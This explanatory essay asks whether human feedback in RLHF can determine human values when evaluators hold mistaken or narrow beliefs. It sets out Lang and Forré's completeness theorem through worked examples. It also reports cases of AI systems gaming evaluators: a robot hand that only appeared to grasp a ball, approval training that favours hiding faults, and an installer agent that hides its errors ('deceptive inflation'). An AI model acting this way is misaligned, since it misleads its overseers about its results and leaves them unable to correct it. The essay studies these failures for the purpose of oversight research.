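# Are Human Beliefs Diverse Enough for a Learner to Infer Human Values?

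## Learning what people value from feedback that rests on their beliefs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. People rate examples of the system's behaviour or say which of two examples they prefer. A program uses their answers to fit a numerical model of what they value. This model then scores the system's behaviour during reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training that makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

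The method is attractive because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not specify. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people without special expertise to choose between pairs of short clips of agents' behaviour. Programs learned to play Atari games and simulated robots learned to move about from those choices, although people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. OpenAI's post on this research, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took an evaluator less than an hour. A scoring formula that the team spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip. Chatbot developers later adopted the method. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) names ChatGPT, Gemini,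 Llama 2 and Claude among the models trained partly with RLHF or a variant of it.

This procedure depends on inferring values from answers. The usual assumption is that a person tends to pick the better of two clips, and does so more reliably when the gap in value is larger. Lang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, if the person also sees everything that happened, enough of these choices determine how much better any course of behaviour is than any other. The choices don't reveal a constant added to the value of everything, but such a constant doesn't affect which behaviour is best. So feedback can in principle be enough to infer people's values if they judge what really happened, though they often judge something else.

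### The robot hand that seemed to grasp

The 2017 project ran into this difficulty. One task required a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and evaluators judged the attempts from video. OpenAI reported that the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball and rewarded the attempts. The model fitted to their judgments therefore gave high scores to hovering in the right line of sight, and further training made the robot better at hovering. To fix this, the team drew thick white lines into the scene so that evaluators could estimate depth.

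Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, take up the same case and propose changing the learning instead. They are concerned with supervising AI systems whose abilities exceed those of their supervisors, where nobody can count on a few drawn lines to correct the evaluators' mistakes. The evaluators' approval was in one sense correct, because they wanted a grasp and thought they saw one. The learner (the program that infers the values) should therefore attribute the approval to the grasp they believed they saw, not to the near miss that actually happened. It would then conclude that grasping is good, and training on that conclusion would push the robot towards real grasps. This works even if the hand has never grasped anything, because a learner can find out how people value an outcome that has not yet occurred, as long as somebody believed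 that it had.

By the same reasoning, the repair does not help if evaluators never believe, even mistakenly, that an outcome has occurred, because none of their judgements then depends on how much they like or dislike it. Suppose a firm grip sometimes cracks the ball, but the crack is too fine to show on video. The evaluators would mind a cracked ball, but they never believe they are looking at one. Even if the learner attributes every judgement to the right belief, the judgements give it no evidence of how much the evaluators mind cracks.

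Unlike an ordinary shortage of data, this problem would not be solved by collecting more judgements of the same kind. DeepMind's (2017) post on the joint project describes a case of shortage. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, the fitted model had to estimate the value of situations nobody had judged, and it could overestimate that value. One agent settled into hitting a ball back and forth instead of winning or losing the point. More feedback could have corrected the estimate. But if evaluators cannot see cracks, no amount of their feedback would change the learner's estimate of how bad cracks are.

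### The basic terms in one example

Suppose a robot cleans a flat while the owner is at work. Each afternoon it sends a photograph, and the owner rates the cleaning.

A *trajectory* is one complete course of behaviour, in this case an afternoon's cleaning. Its *features* are the properties the owner cares about, here a clean floor, a broken vase and scratches on the boards under the rug. *Feature strengths* are numbers that measure how far each feature is actually present in a given trajectory. *Feature weights*, which Lang and Forré call the reward object, are numbers that measure how much the owner likes or dislikes each feature. Multiplying each strength by its weight and adding up the products gives a total that measures how good the afternoon was by the owner's own values. The learner has to recover the *return function*, which gives this total for every possible trajectory.

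The owner, however, judges from the photograph. The *observation* is whatever a person is given to judge. It may show all of a trajectory, part of one, or a made-up case. The owner uses it to form a *feature belief*, a list of numbers for the extent to which the owner thinks each feature is present. The table gives invented figures for an afternoon when the robot dragged an armchair across the floorboards and then put the rug back.

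| Feature | Feature weight | Feature strength | Feature belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean floor | +4 | 1 | 1 |
| Broken vase | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Scratches under the rug | −6 | 1 | 0 |
| Total value | | −2 | +4 |

The owner rates the afternoon at +4, though its true value is −2. A *naive learner*, which treats feedback as a rating of what really happened, attributes the +4 to an afternoon with scratched boards. A *belief-aware learner* attributes it to the owner's belief in a clean floor, an intact vase and unscratched boards, and so gets the weight of a clean floor right. But if the rug lies flat in every photograph, the third number in the owner's belief is always 0, so the weight of −6 never affects a rating. The ratings would be the same if that weight were 0 or +20. Comparisons have the same problem. In the model that Lang and colleagues use, a choice between two observations depends on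 the difference between their believed values, and a feature that the owner never believes is present doesn't affect that difference.

A gap can also be a missing combination. Suppose the owner assumes that whenever the robot cleans the floor, it also airs the rooms. The ratings then show only what the two tasks are worth together. If they are worth +5 together, the learner cannot infer how much each is worth, which matters once the robot can do one without the other.

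### Narrow beliefs and mistaken beliefs

The owner's belief in the table is false, but that isn't why the learner can't infer the weight of scratches. Suppose the rug lies askew one day and a shadow on the boards looks like a scratch. The owner believes the floor is clean but scratched, and rates the afternoon at −2. This belief is also false, but a belief-aware learner can still subtract the earlier +4 from −2 to get the correct weight, −6.

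Suppose instead that an owner inspects everything, even under the rug, every evening of a trial month, and the robot happens to do careful work throughout. The owner's beliefs are all true, but none of them includes a scratch, so the learner has no information about scratches when the robot later switches to a faster programme that causes them.

Mistaken beliefs differ from the facts, while narrow beliefs leave out outcomes, or combinations of outcomes, that the system could bring about. Lang and Forré give examples of both. Knowing what the person believed is enough, in principle, for the learner to correct for mistaken beliefs, but narrow beliefs remain a problem however well the learner knows them.

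Knowing what the person believed is difficult in itself, and other researchers have approached the problem in different ways. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) similarly proposes modeling what annotators know and how they judge, then adjusting the standard formula that links values to choices, when knowledge gaps, limited resources or cognitive biases make their feedback unreliable. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) examines what evaluators believe an agent can do, rather than what they believe it has just done.

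A narrow range of beliefs is most worrying when the feature missing from them is a bad one. Lang and Forré point out that the learner can find out that a feature is bad only if the evaluator sometimes believes it is present. Whether this happens depends on the setup. There is some reason to expect that it won't, since training on approval can favour systems that hide their faults, so the evaluator may not believe the faults are present. In an example by Lang and colleagues, a software assistant hides the error messages from a failed installation.

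Diversity of belief here means the range of things that one evaluator comes to believe across everything they judge, not disagreement between people. A thousand owners with opposed tastes in housekeeping would disagree a great deal, but if they all looked at photographs with the rug in place, their beliefs about scratches would be equally narrow. Lang and colleagues separate the two by assuming one evaluator with fixed values, and they distinguish their work from research on evaluators whose preferences differ. They defend the assumption by pointing to cases in which a written constitution or specification guides the evaluators' choices, so that many people judge more or less as one. Real groups of evaluators will fit this assumption only roughly, but it makes clear that the problem would remain even if everyone agreed about values.

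### When an inference problem is well-posed

The mathematician Jacques Hadamard proposed in 1902 that a problem is *well-posed* if a solution exists, is unique, and is stable, meaning that it varies continuously with the data. Problems that require working backwards from effects to causes are often not well-posed. A standard example is reconstructing yesterday's temperatures along a metal bar from today's readings, because tiny differences in the readings can correspond to very different temperatures yesterday. Inferring values from feedback also requires working backwards, because people's values and beliefs together produce their feedback.

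In the example of the owner and the robot, existence means that at least one set of feature weights the learner considers fits the owner's ratings. This fails if the owner rates on a whim or cares about something missing from the learner's list of features, such as noise that disturbs the neighbours.

Uniqueness means that every set of weights that fits the ratings gives the same return function. Photographs with the rug always in place break this requirement only because the robot can scratch the boards. If it were too light to scratch them, no possible afternoon would contain a scratch, and the learner could get the weight of scratches wrong without misjudging any afternoon. How varied a person's beliefs must be therefore depends on what the system can do. The same owner may need a wider range of beliefs if the robot has more ways to help and to cause damage.

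Stability concerns how small errors in the ratings affect the inferred weights. Suppose that one photograph leads the owner to suspect a scratch very faintly, with a strength of 0.01. If the rating falls by 0.06, dividing by 0.01 gives a unique weight of −6. But an error of up to 0.05 in the rating can put the inferred weight anywhere between −11 and −1. Strictly speaking, the problem still meets Hadamard's third requirement, because a small enough error would change the weight only slightly. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-conditioned. Meeting the requirement is of little help to a learner that has to use real people's ratings, since their errors may be larger than that.

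Lang and Forré made the uniqueness requirement precise. They state a condition on the evaluator's feature beliefs and the system's possible trajectories that ensures only one return function fits the feedback. Their theory does not establish whether real people's beliefs meet this condition. That is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a programmer reading code line by line and a customer looking at a finished product.

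## When a person's beliefs are varied enough to fix their values

Lang and Forré derive their condition from two equations, one for the true value of a trajectory and one for the feedback on an observation. Both equations contain the same feature weights, so a learner might be able to infer the values from the feedback.

### The two equations

Let n be the number of features the evaluator cares about, and call their weights w₁ to wₙ. For a trajectory ξ (the Greek letter xi), let λ₁(ξ) to λₙ(ξ) be the feature strengths. The return function G is then

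G(ξ) = λ₁(ξ)w₁ + λ₂(ξ)w₂ + … + λₙ(ξ)wₙ

The evaluator has only an observation o, and forms a feature belief with entries ε₁(o) to εₙ(o). The feedback F is the same sum, with what the evaluator believes in place of what happened:

F(o) = ε₁(o)w₁ + ε₂(o)w₂ + … + εₙ(o)wₙ

On the afternoon when the robot dragged the armchair across the boards, G was −2 and F was +4.

The learner has the feedback and a belief model, which consists of the features, their strengths in every possible trajectory, the evaluator's feature belief for every observation, and a set V of weights that the learner considers possible. It must infer G without knowing the actual weights.

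The entries of a belief can be fractions. If an owner thinks there is a 30% chance that the vase is broken, the entry for a broken vase is 0.3, and a weight of −10 on that feature lowers the rating by 3. In the 2024 paper by Lang and colleagues, the evaluator assigns a probability to each whole trajectory, and a feature belief is the average of the feature strengths, weighted by those probabilities. The two equations need only the belief's entries, so they also cover an evaluator who has never pictured a whole trajectory, or who believes something that no possible trajectory would make true.

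It helps to write the equations more compactly. Put the feature strengths of each trajectory in a row of a table called Λ (a capital lambda), and the feature belief for each observation in a row of a table called E. If w stands for the whole list of weights, then

G = Λw and F = Ew.

The learner is given Λ, E and F, and has to find Λw. One way is to solve F = Ew for w, but this may not be possible and isn't always necessary.

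### What the feedback leaves open

Suppose w is the true list of weights and w′ is another list in V. The two lists fit the same feedback exactly when Ew′ = Ew, or equivalently when Ed = 0, where d = w′ − w. The set of all d that satisfy Ed = 0 is called the kernel of E, written ker E. It contains every change to the weights that would leave all the feedback the same.

The learner has to consider only those changes that keep the weights inside V. If V is closed under adding and scaling, as it is when V contains all lists of n numbers, then the difference between two lists in V is also in V, so d has to lie in both ker E and V. Changing the weights by d changes the return function by Λd. The differences between the true return function and the others that fit the same feedback therefore make up the set

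Λ(ker E ∩ V),

where ∩ means "the part that both sets share". This is Lang and Forré's formula for the ambiguity. To get it, one takes every change to the weights that would alter no feedback and that the learner has not ruled out, and calculates how each one would alter the value of the trajectories.

Take the owner who assumes that the robot airs the rooms whenever it cleans the floor. Suppose a clean floor is really worth 3 and fresh air 2. Every belief is either (1, 1) or (0, 0), so the ratings are 5 and 0. Adding any number t to the weight of a clean floor and subtracting it from the weight of fresh air leaves both ratings unchanged. The kernel therefore consists of the lists (t, −t). If the robot can do one job without the other, the possible trajectories include these:

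| What the robot did | Feature strengths | True value | Other values that fit the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned and aired | (1, 1) | 5 | 5 only |
| Cleaned only | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 + t, for any t |
| Aired only | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 − t, for any t |

The learner's errors about the separate jobs must add up to zero, so if it overestimates the value of a clean floor by 4, it underestimates the value of fresh air by 4.

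The formula for the ambiguity depends only on Λ, E and V, which all belong to the belief model, and not on the true weights. Anyone with a belief model can therefore calculate what an evaluator's feedback will leave ambiguous before the evaluator has rated anything.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the ambiguity contains only zero, so that just one return function fits the feedback. Completeness does not require the weights to be unique. Suppose the robot mops with a pine-scented cleaner, so that a clean floor and a smell of pine always have the same strength, both in fact and in the owner's beliefs. The learner cannot tell from the ratings whether the owner likes the cleanliness or the smell, and the kernel again contains every list (t, −t). But Λ maps all these lists to zero, because no possible afternoon has one without the other. The learner can attribute all the value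 to the smell and still value every afternoon correctly. If somebody later filled the robot with an unscented cleaner, new trajectories would become possible, and the same ratings would no longer be enough to determine the return function.

### The completeness theorem and its proof

The spanning condition requires the feature strengths of every possible trajectory to lie in the span of the evaluator's feature beliefs. This means that each row of Λ can be built by scaling and adding rows of E. Lang and Forré prove that a belief model that meets this condition is complete (Theorem 2.11 in the February 2025 version). The journal version, published that August in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, has an extra section before this point, so the theorem number may be different there.

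The proof is short. Take any possible trajectory ξ. By the spanning condition there are observations o₁ to oₘ and numbers c₁ to cₘ such that, for every feature i,

λᵢ(ξ) = c₁εᵢ(o₁) + … + cₘεᵢ(oₘ).

Multiply both sides by the weight wᵢ and add up over all the features. The left side becomes the value of the trajectory. On the right, the terms that belong to each observation add up to the feedback on that observation. So

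G(ξ) = c₁F(o₁) + … + cₘF(oₘ).

The weights no longer appear in the equation. The learner knows every rating on the right and can calculate c₁ to cₘ from the belief model, so only one return for ξ is possible. The same is true of every possible trajectory, so only one return function fits the feedback.

The learner can use the last equation to value a course of behaviour that nobody has judged. It expresses the behaviour's feature strengths as a mixture of the evaluator's beliefs, then mixes the ratings in the same proportions. It doesn't need to find out how much the evaluator cares about any single feature.

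If no weights are ruled out in advance, so that V contains every list of n numbers, then the spanning condition is also necessary. To see why, suppose the feature strengths λ(ξ) of some possible trajectory lie outside the span of the beliefs. Then λ(ξ) is the sum of a part p inside the span and a remainder r at right angles to it. Two lists are at right angles if their dot product, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products, is zero. The remainder r is not zero, because otherwise λ(ξ) would lie in the span.

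If we add t times r to the true weights, the feedback on an observation changes by t times the dot product of r with a feature belief, which is zero because r is at right angles to every belief. But the value of the trajectory ξ changes by t times the dot product of r with p + r. The part with p is zero, which leaves t times the dot product of r with itself. That dot product is the sum of the squares of r's entries, so it is greater than zero. We can therefore give the trajectory any value by choosing t, without changing any of the ratings.

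For the owner who assumes that cleaning and airing go together, the beliefs span all multiples of (1, 1). The strengths for cleaning only, (1, 0), are the sum of (0.5, 0.5), which is in the span, and (0.5, −0.5), which is at right angles to it. Adding twice (0.5, −0.5) to the true weights of 3 and 2 gives 4 and 1. The rating for an afternoon on which the owner believes the robot did both jobs is still 5, but the value of cleaning alone rises from 3 to 4.

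When the spanning condition fails, the feedback therefore gives no information at all about the value of some trajectories. This applies only if V contains every list of weights. A learner that rules out some weights in advance may have a complete belief model even though the spanning condition fails, because it can discard the weights that would otherwise fit the feedback equally well.

The proof deals with each trajectory separately, so trajectories outside the span do not affect the result for those inside it. In the example, the learner correctly infers the value of doing both jobs, no matter how wrong it is about the value of doing only one.

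### Four children's stories

Lang and Forré illustrate completeness with an example about children's stories that has four features and four ratings. To picture it, suppose that the features are frightening scenes, jokes, rhymes and moralising, and call the stories A, B, C and D. A reader's beliefs and ratings are as follows:

| Story | Frightening scenes | Jokes | Rhymes | Moralising | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
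| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The table does not record what the stories are really like. Story A, for example, may contain a joke that the reader missed. The rating depends on what the reader believes, and the learner needs no other information about these four stories.

Call the unknown weights w₁ (frightening scenes), w₂ (jokes), w₃ (rhymes) and w₄ (moralising). Each story gives an equation:

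- A: w₁ + w₄ = −3
- B: w₂ + w₄ = 1
- C: w₃ + w₄ = 0
- D: 3w₂ + 2w₄ = 4

The equation for story B gives w₂ = 1 − w₄. Substituting this into the equation for story D gives 3 − 3w₄ + 2w₄ = 4, so w₄ = −1 and w₂ = 2. The equations for A and C then give w₁ = −2 and w₃ = 1. This reader dislikes frightening scenes and, to a lesser degree, moralising. The reader strongly likes jokes and likes rhymes somewhat less.

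The reader believed that every story with a frightening scene or a rhyme also contained moralising. The learner can still separate the weights because stories B and D combine jokes and moralising in different proportions, one to one in B and three to two in D. If the reader had believed instead that D contained three units of each, D's entries would have been three times B's. The learner could then have predicted D's rating of 3 from B's rating of 1, and would have learned nothing new from it. The weight of moralising could have been any number t, with weights of −3 − t, 1 − t and −t for the other features.

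Now suppose the system writes a story that nobody has rated, with one frightening scene, one joke, one rhyme and no moralising. Its feature strengths are (1, 1, 1, 0), so with the known weights its value is −2 + 2 + 1 = 1.

The learner can get the same answer from the ratings alone, by the recipe in the proof. It needs a mixture of the four beliefs that comes to (1, 1, 1, 0). Only story A involves a frightening scene and only story C involves a rhyme, so each must have a coefficient of 1. Call the coefficients of B and D b and d. To get one unit of jokes, b + 3d must equal 1. To get no moralising, 1 + b + 1 + 2d must equal 0, so b + 2d = −2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d = 3, and then b = −8. The mixture is

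1 × (1, 0, 0, 1) − 8 × (0, 1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 0, 1, 1) + 3 × (0, 3, 0, 2) = (1, 1, 1, 0),

and the same mixture of ratings is

1 × (−3) − 8 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 4 = 1.

The coefficients serve only to cancel the moralising that came with everything the reader judged. They don't describe the new story, which doesn't contain "minus eight" of story B. They cancel the moralising perfectly here because the ratings are exact, but an error in the rating of story B would be multiplied by eight.

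With only stories A, B and C, the new story could have any value, because its value would be −2 − 3t, where t is the unknown weight of moralising, and no rating would limit t. The learner could still work out the value of some stories it had not seen. For example, a story with a frightening scene, a joke and two units of moralising has strengths (1, 1, 0, 2), which are the strengths of A and B added together, so its value is −3 + 1 = −2 whatever t is.

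### Counting independent beliefs

Whether an evaluator's beliefs are diverse in the sense that the theorem requires depends on how many of them are independent. The number of ratings is a poor guide to this. A belief is independent of a set of others if scaling and adding the others cannot produce it. The rank of E is the largest number of independent beliefs among its rows.

Suppose the robot's owner looks at 100 photographs. The floor seems clean in 60 of them and half clean in the other 40, and the owner never suspects any damage. If each belief is written as a vector of the features clean floor, broken vase and scratches, the owner's beliefs are (1, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0). These vectors point in the same direction, so the 100 photographs produce only one independent belief.

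The possible trajectories determine how many independent beliefs the learner needs. If their feature strengths contain k independent lists, and the learner has ruled out no weights, the evaluator must have at least k independent beliefs, because fewer than k lists cannot span a k-dimensional space. This number can be much smaller than the number of trajectories. A system may be able to write billions of children's stories, but if the reader cares about only four features, k is at most 4 and four well-chosen stories are enough. It can also be smaller than the number of features, as with the pine-scented cleaner, where two features always rise and fall together.

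Having k independent beliefs does not guarantee completeness, though, because they may point in the wrong directions. Suppose the vase stands on a shelf that the robot cannot reach. Then the robot's trajectories vary in only two ways, in how clean the floor is and how scratched the boards are. The owner doesn't know that the vase is safe and sometimes worries about it. The owner's beliefs include (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0), which are independent, so there are as many independent beliefs as ways the trajectories vary. But from the second belief the learner learns only how the owner feels about breaking the vase, which the robot cannot do, and it learns nothing about how the owner feels about scratches.

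This mismatch cannot arise if the evaluator believes only in things that could happen. When every feature belief is an average over possible trajectories, as in the model with probabilities for whole trajectories, the span of the beliefs lies inside the span of the feature strengths. The two spans are then identical if they have the same number of dimensions, so comparing their dimensions is enough to tell whether they match.

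The stories show that an evaluator needs neither a separate belief about each feature nor a belief in every combination the system could produce. The reader of A, B, C and D never believed that a story combined a frightening scene with a joke, but the learner could still work out the value of such a story. This is because a story's value in this framework is the sum of the values of its features, so a joke is worth the same whatever else is in the story.

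That assumption often fails. A parent might dislike frightening scenes and like jokes, yet be especially fond of a frightening scene that ends in a joke. A sum of separate weights can represent this preference only if "frightening scene together with a joke" counts as an additional feature. Suppose the parent rates a story with only a frightening scene at −2, one with only a joke at 2, and one with both at 3. The beliefs are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the weight of the combination is 3, which a learner could not infer from the first two ratings alone.

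Additional features of this kind can quickly raise the number of independent beliefs the learner needs. With ten features that are each present or absent, allowing for every pair adds 45 more, for 55 in total. Allowing for every possible combination gives 1,023. If the system can produce all these combinations, and the learner has no grounds for ruling out any weights, the evaluator needs 1,023 independent beliefs instead of ten. A person's beliefs therefore need to be much more diverse if the value they place on each feature depends on which others are present than if they value each feature separately.

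With features for combinations, the learner also has to know more about a person's beliefs. If a reader thinks a story has a 50% chance of containing a frightening scene and a 50% chance of containing a joke, the learner still needs to know how likely the reader thinks it is to contain both. That could be anything from 0 to 50%, depending on whether the reader expects them to go together.

### Why the beliefs need not be accurate

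The spanning condition can hold even when no belief matches the trajectory that prompted it. Suppose the robot shows a green light when it has watered the plants and a blue light when it has aired the rooms, but its owner thinks green means the rooms were aired and blue means the plants were watered. Watering the plants is worth 3 to the owner, and airing the rooms is worth 1.

| What the robot did | Feature strengths (watered, aired) | Feature belief | Rating |
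|---|---|---|---|
| Watered the plants | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Aired the rooms | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 |

The owner is wrong every afternoon, but the beliefs (0, 1) and (1, 0) are independent and span everything the robot can do. A learner that accounts for the mix-up assigns the 3 to watering and the 1 to airing, and so infers the owner's values perfectly. A learner that doesn't account for it swaps the two weights, even though the beliefs are just as varied.

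Another owner has a robot with only one light, which comes on after either job. On seeing it, this owner reasonably thinks that each job is equally likely, so the belief is always (0.5, 0.5) and the rating is always 2. The learner can infer only that the two weights add up to 4. The owner who mixes up the lights has beliefs that are further from the truth by the usual measure of distance, but gives more useful feedback because each trajectory still leads to a different belief.

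In general, an evaluator's errors do not harm completeness if the learner knows what they are and could in principle undo them. For example, the learner can undo the errors of an evaluator who always sees half as many jokes as there are, or who mistakes every joke for a rhyme and every rhyme for a joke. If the evaluator can't tell jokes from rhymes, however, the learner can't undo the error.

Even the harmless kind of error can keep the learner from finding out what it needs if the system's behaviour is limited. Suppose the robot can water the plants but cannot open windows to air the rooms. An owner who mixes up the lights will always believe that the robot has aired the rooms. From the ratings, the learner can tell how much the owner values fresh air, but it finds out nothing about the value of watering the plants, the only task this robot can do. An owner who knew what the lights meant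 would have provided a sufficient belief on the first afternoon.

### What the learner has to know already

The theorem reaches a strong conclusion because it assumes the learner already knows a lot. The learner must have the right list of features, including every property that affects the evaluator's judgement. It must also know how strongly each feature is present in every trajectory the system could produce. This is a hard requirement to meet when a system does things its supervisors cannot assess. Some person or program must be able to tell that the boards under the rug are scratched, even though the owner cannot.

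The learner must know the evaluator's beliefs just as precisely. People rarely report their beliefs as a list of numbers, and the learner can't tell from a rating what belief lies behind it. Lang and Forré look for ways to rely less on a precise belief model, and they tentatively propose using the internal representations of adapted foundation models in place of the evaluator's beliefs.

The evaluator must also give numerical ratings on a scale whose zero the learner knows. Suppose the reader of the four stories starts from an unknown baseline b for an unremarkable story and adds or subtracts points from there. The baseline acts as a fifth feature, present to the same degree in every story and every belief, so the learner has five unknowns and only four ratings. If the baseline counts as part of a story's value, the new story with strengths (1, 1, 1, 0) is worth 1 + 4b, which could be any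 number. The learner could solve this with one more rating, of a story that the reader believes has no frightening scenes, jokes, rhymes or moralising, because that rating would equal b.

The learner can partly test some of these assumptions. Once an evaluator has enough independent beliefs, the learner can predict every further rating and compare its predictions with the actual ratings. If the reader believes that a fifth story has strengths of (1, 1, 0, 2), the rating should be −2. A rating of 3 would mean that something in the belief model is wrong. The reader may care about a feature that is not on the list, may like some combination for its own sake, or may have believed something other than what the learner assumed. One surprising rating is not enough to tell which. The test also cannot detect some mistakes. If the learner does not know that the owner has mixed up the two lights, it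 can reverse the weights of watering and airing and still predict all of that owner's ratings correctly.

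## How beliefs fall short, and what the learner then gets wrong

An evaluator's beliefs can fail to span what a system can do because the evaluator overlooks a feature, always assumes that two features come together, never sees the relevant facts, or has no concept for what happened. The cause affects what a learner infers. A naive learner usually settles on a definite but wrong answer, while a belief-aware learner finds that many answers fit. This is an improvement only if the belief-aware learner responds sensibly to that ambiguity.

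### A security flaw that nobody notices

Lang and Forré describe a programmer who reviews code written by an AI system and cares about four features: security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. They don't specify the weights, so suppose they are −5, −2, 1 and 3. The programmer reads the first three blocks of code correctly but overlooks a flaw in the fourth. Each list gives the amount of each feature in the order above, so a block can have three syntax errors.

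| Block | Feature strengths | Feature belief | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Q | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 4 |
| R | (0, 3, 0, 2) | (0, 3, 0, 2) | 0 |
| S | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 3 |

Block S is really worth −2, but the programmer rates it at 3.

Both learners can work out three of the weights. The ratings of P and R give −2 for a syntax error and 3 for validity, and the rating of Q then gives 1 for simplicity. The learners differ over block S. The naive learner attributes the rating of S to the real strengths, so it concludes that the weight of a flaw plus 3 equals 3, and infers that the weight of a flaw is 0. All four ratings then fit perfectly, so the naive learner has no sign that anything is wrong.

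The belief-aware learner knows that the programmer saw no flaw in S, so the rating confirms that validity is worth 3 but gives no information about the weight of flaws, which could be any number t. Lang and Forré point out that one of the return functions fitting the ratings rewards security flaws.

The naive learner's mistake becomes serious when flaws bring an advantage. Suppose the system can write plain valid code, with strengths (0, 0, 0, 1), or can simplify the code by leaving out a check on user input. The simpler version is still valid but has a flaw, so its strengths are (1, 0, 1, 1).

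| Code | True value | Naive learner's value | Belief-aware learner's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and valid | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Simple, valid and flawed | −1 | 4 | 4 + t |

The naive learner scores the flawed version higher, and training on its scores would lose the programmer 4 points per block. The belief-aware learner chooses correctly only if it estimates t to be below −1.

Knowing the programmer's beliefs doesn't guarantee this. When several sets of weights fit equally well, a common convention is to pick the one with the lowest sum of squares, which here gives t = 0. A belief-aware learner that followed this convention would get the same weights as the naive learner and make the same bad choice.

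### What one noticed flaw changes

A fifth block, T, has the same real strengths as S, but this time the programmer spots the flaw. The programmer rates T at 3 − 5 = −2, which is 3 points for validity minus 5 for the flaw.

The belief-aware learner compares this rating with the 3 for block S. The programmer's two beliefs differ only by one flaw, so the learner correctly infers that a flaw has weight −2 − 3 = −5. Lang and Forré use this extension to show that a learner can still infer correctly despite a misread block, as long as the evaluator notices a flaw somewhere else and the learner knows which flaw the evaluator noticed.

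The naive learner treats S and T as the same kind of code, but their ratings are 3 and −2, so no set of weights fits both. The usual compromise is a least-squares fit, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. It assigns such code the average rating, 0.5. Subtracting 3 for validity leaves a weight of −2.5 for a flaw.

More generally, if the programmer notices a share p of all flaws, and noticing doesn't depend on the other features, the naive learner's estimate tends towards −5p. This is the average effect of a flaw on approval, but it understates how much the programmer minds flaws. If p is one half, the naive learner would accept a flaw in exchange for anything over 2.5 units of simplicity, while the programmer would want more than 5. More ratings wouldn't bring the estimate closer to −5 unless the programmer also became better at noticing flaws.

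The belief-aware learner's success depends on treating all security flaws as one feature. A programmer may notice a password written into the code but miss a subtle flaw in how the program encrypts messages. If the learner treats these as separate features, it can determine the password's weight, but the encryption flaw's weight could still be any number. Treating them as one feature gives the learner a definite weight for both, but only by assuming that the programmer minds them equally.

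### Features that always seem to come together

Evaluators may notice two features and still never form separate beliefs about them. Suppose someone rating a chatbot's answers on a subject they don't know assumes that every confident answer is correct and every hesitant one is wrong. They value confidence at 1 point and correctness at 4, so they rate confident answers at 5 and hesitant ones at 0.

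In fact, the chatbot's confidence and correctness vary independently, so the naive learner sees a rating of 5 for every confident answer, right or wrong, and 0 for every hesitant one. It infers a weight of 5 for confidence and 0 for correctness, which again fits the ratings perfectly. The learner has attributed the evaluator's liking for correct answers to confidence, which the evaluator associates with correctness, whereas the dislike of flaws disappeared from the estimate.

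The belief-aware learner knows only that the two weights add up to 5. If correctness is worth t, confidence is worth 5 − t.

| Answer | True value | Naive learner's value | Belief-aware learner's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Confident and wrong | 1 | 5 | 5 − t |
| Hesitant and correct | 4 | 0 | t |
| Hesitant and wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on the naive learner's values would strongly reward the chatbot for sounding sure of itself but not for being correct. The belief-aware learner avoids this error but can't determine whether a confident wrong answer is better than a hesitant correct one.

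A single exception would let the learner separate the weights. If the evaluator recognises one confident answer as wrong and rates it at 1, the learner can infer that confidence is worth 1 and correctness 4. A weak exception, like the owner's faint suspicion of a scratch, would help much less. If the evaluator gives a hesitant answer only a 10% chance of being correct, any error in the rating becomes ten times as large in the inferred weight of correctness.

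### Facts missing from what the evaluator sees

A more attentive reviewer could have found the flaw in block S, and an expert could have told correct answers from wrong ones. But sometimes the information needed to judge correctly is missing from what the evaluator sees. Lang and colleagues study this problem, which they call partial observability.

In the model, a trajectory is a sequence of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment. The evaluator sees only part of each state. They judge what they see by averaging the values of the sequences that could have occurred, weighted by how likely they think each sequence is.

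Reinforcement learning on a naive learner's estimates therefore favours the policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose results look best to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues work through two examples in which an AI agent installs software and the evaluator reads only a log of the results.

In one of them, the agent installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on the card. Installing the drivers is worth 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also add an instruction that suppresses error messages. This changes nothing if the installation succeeds, but hiding a failure subtracts a further amount, which can be set to 1. If the log shows only the drivers, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failed CUDA installation.

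Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and an evaluator who sees only the drivers in the log thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely. The averages for the agent's options are then as follows:

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

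An agent that hides its errors looks better to the evaluator than one that shows them, even though showing them is the best policy. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the agent looks better than it would under the truly best policy because it makes the evaluator overestimate its results by more on average.

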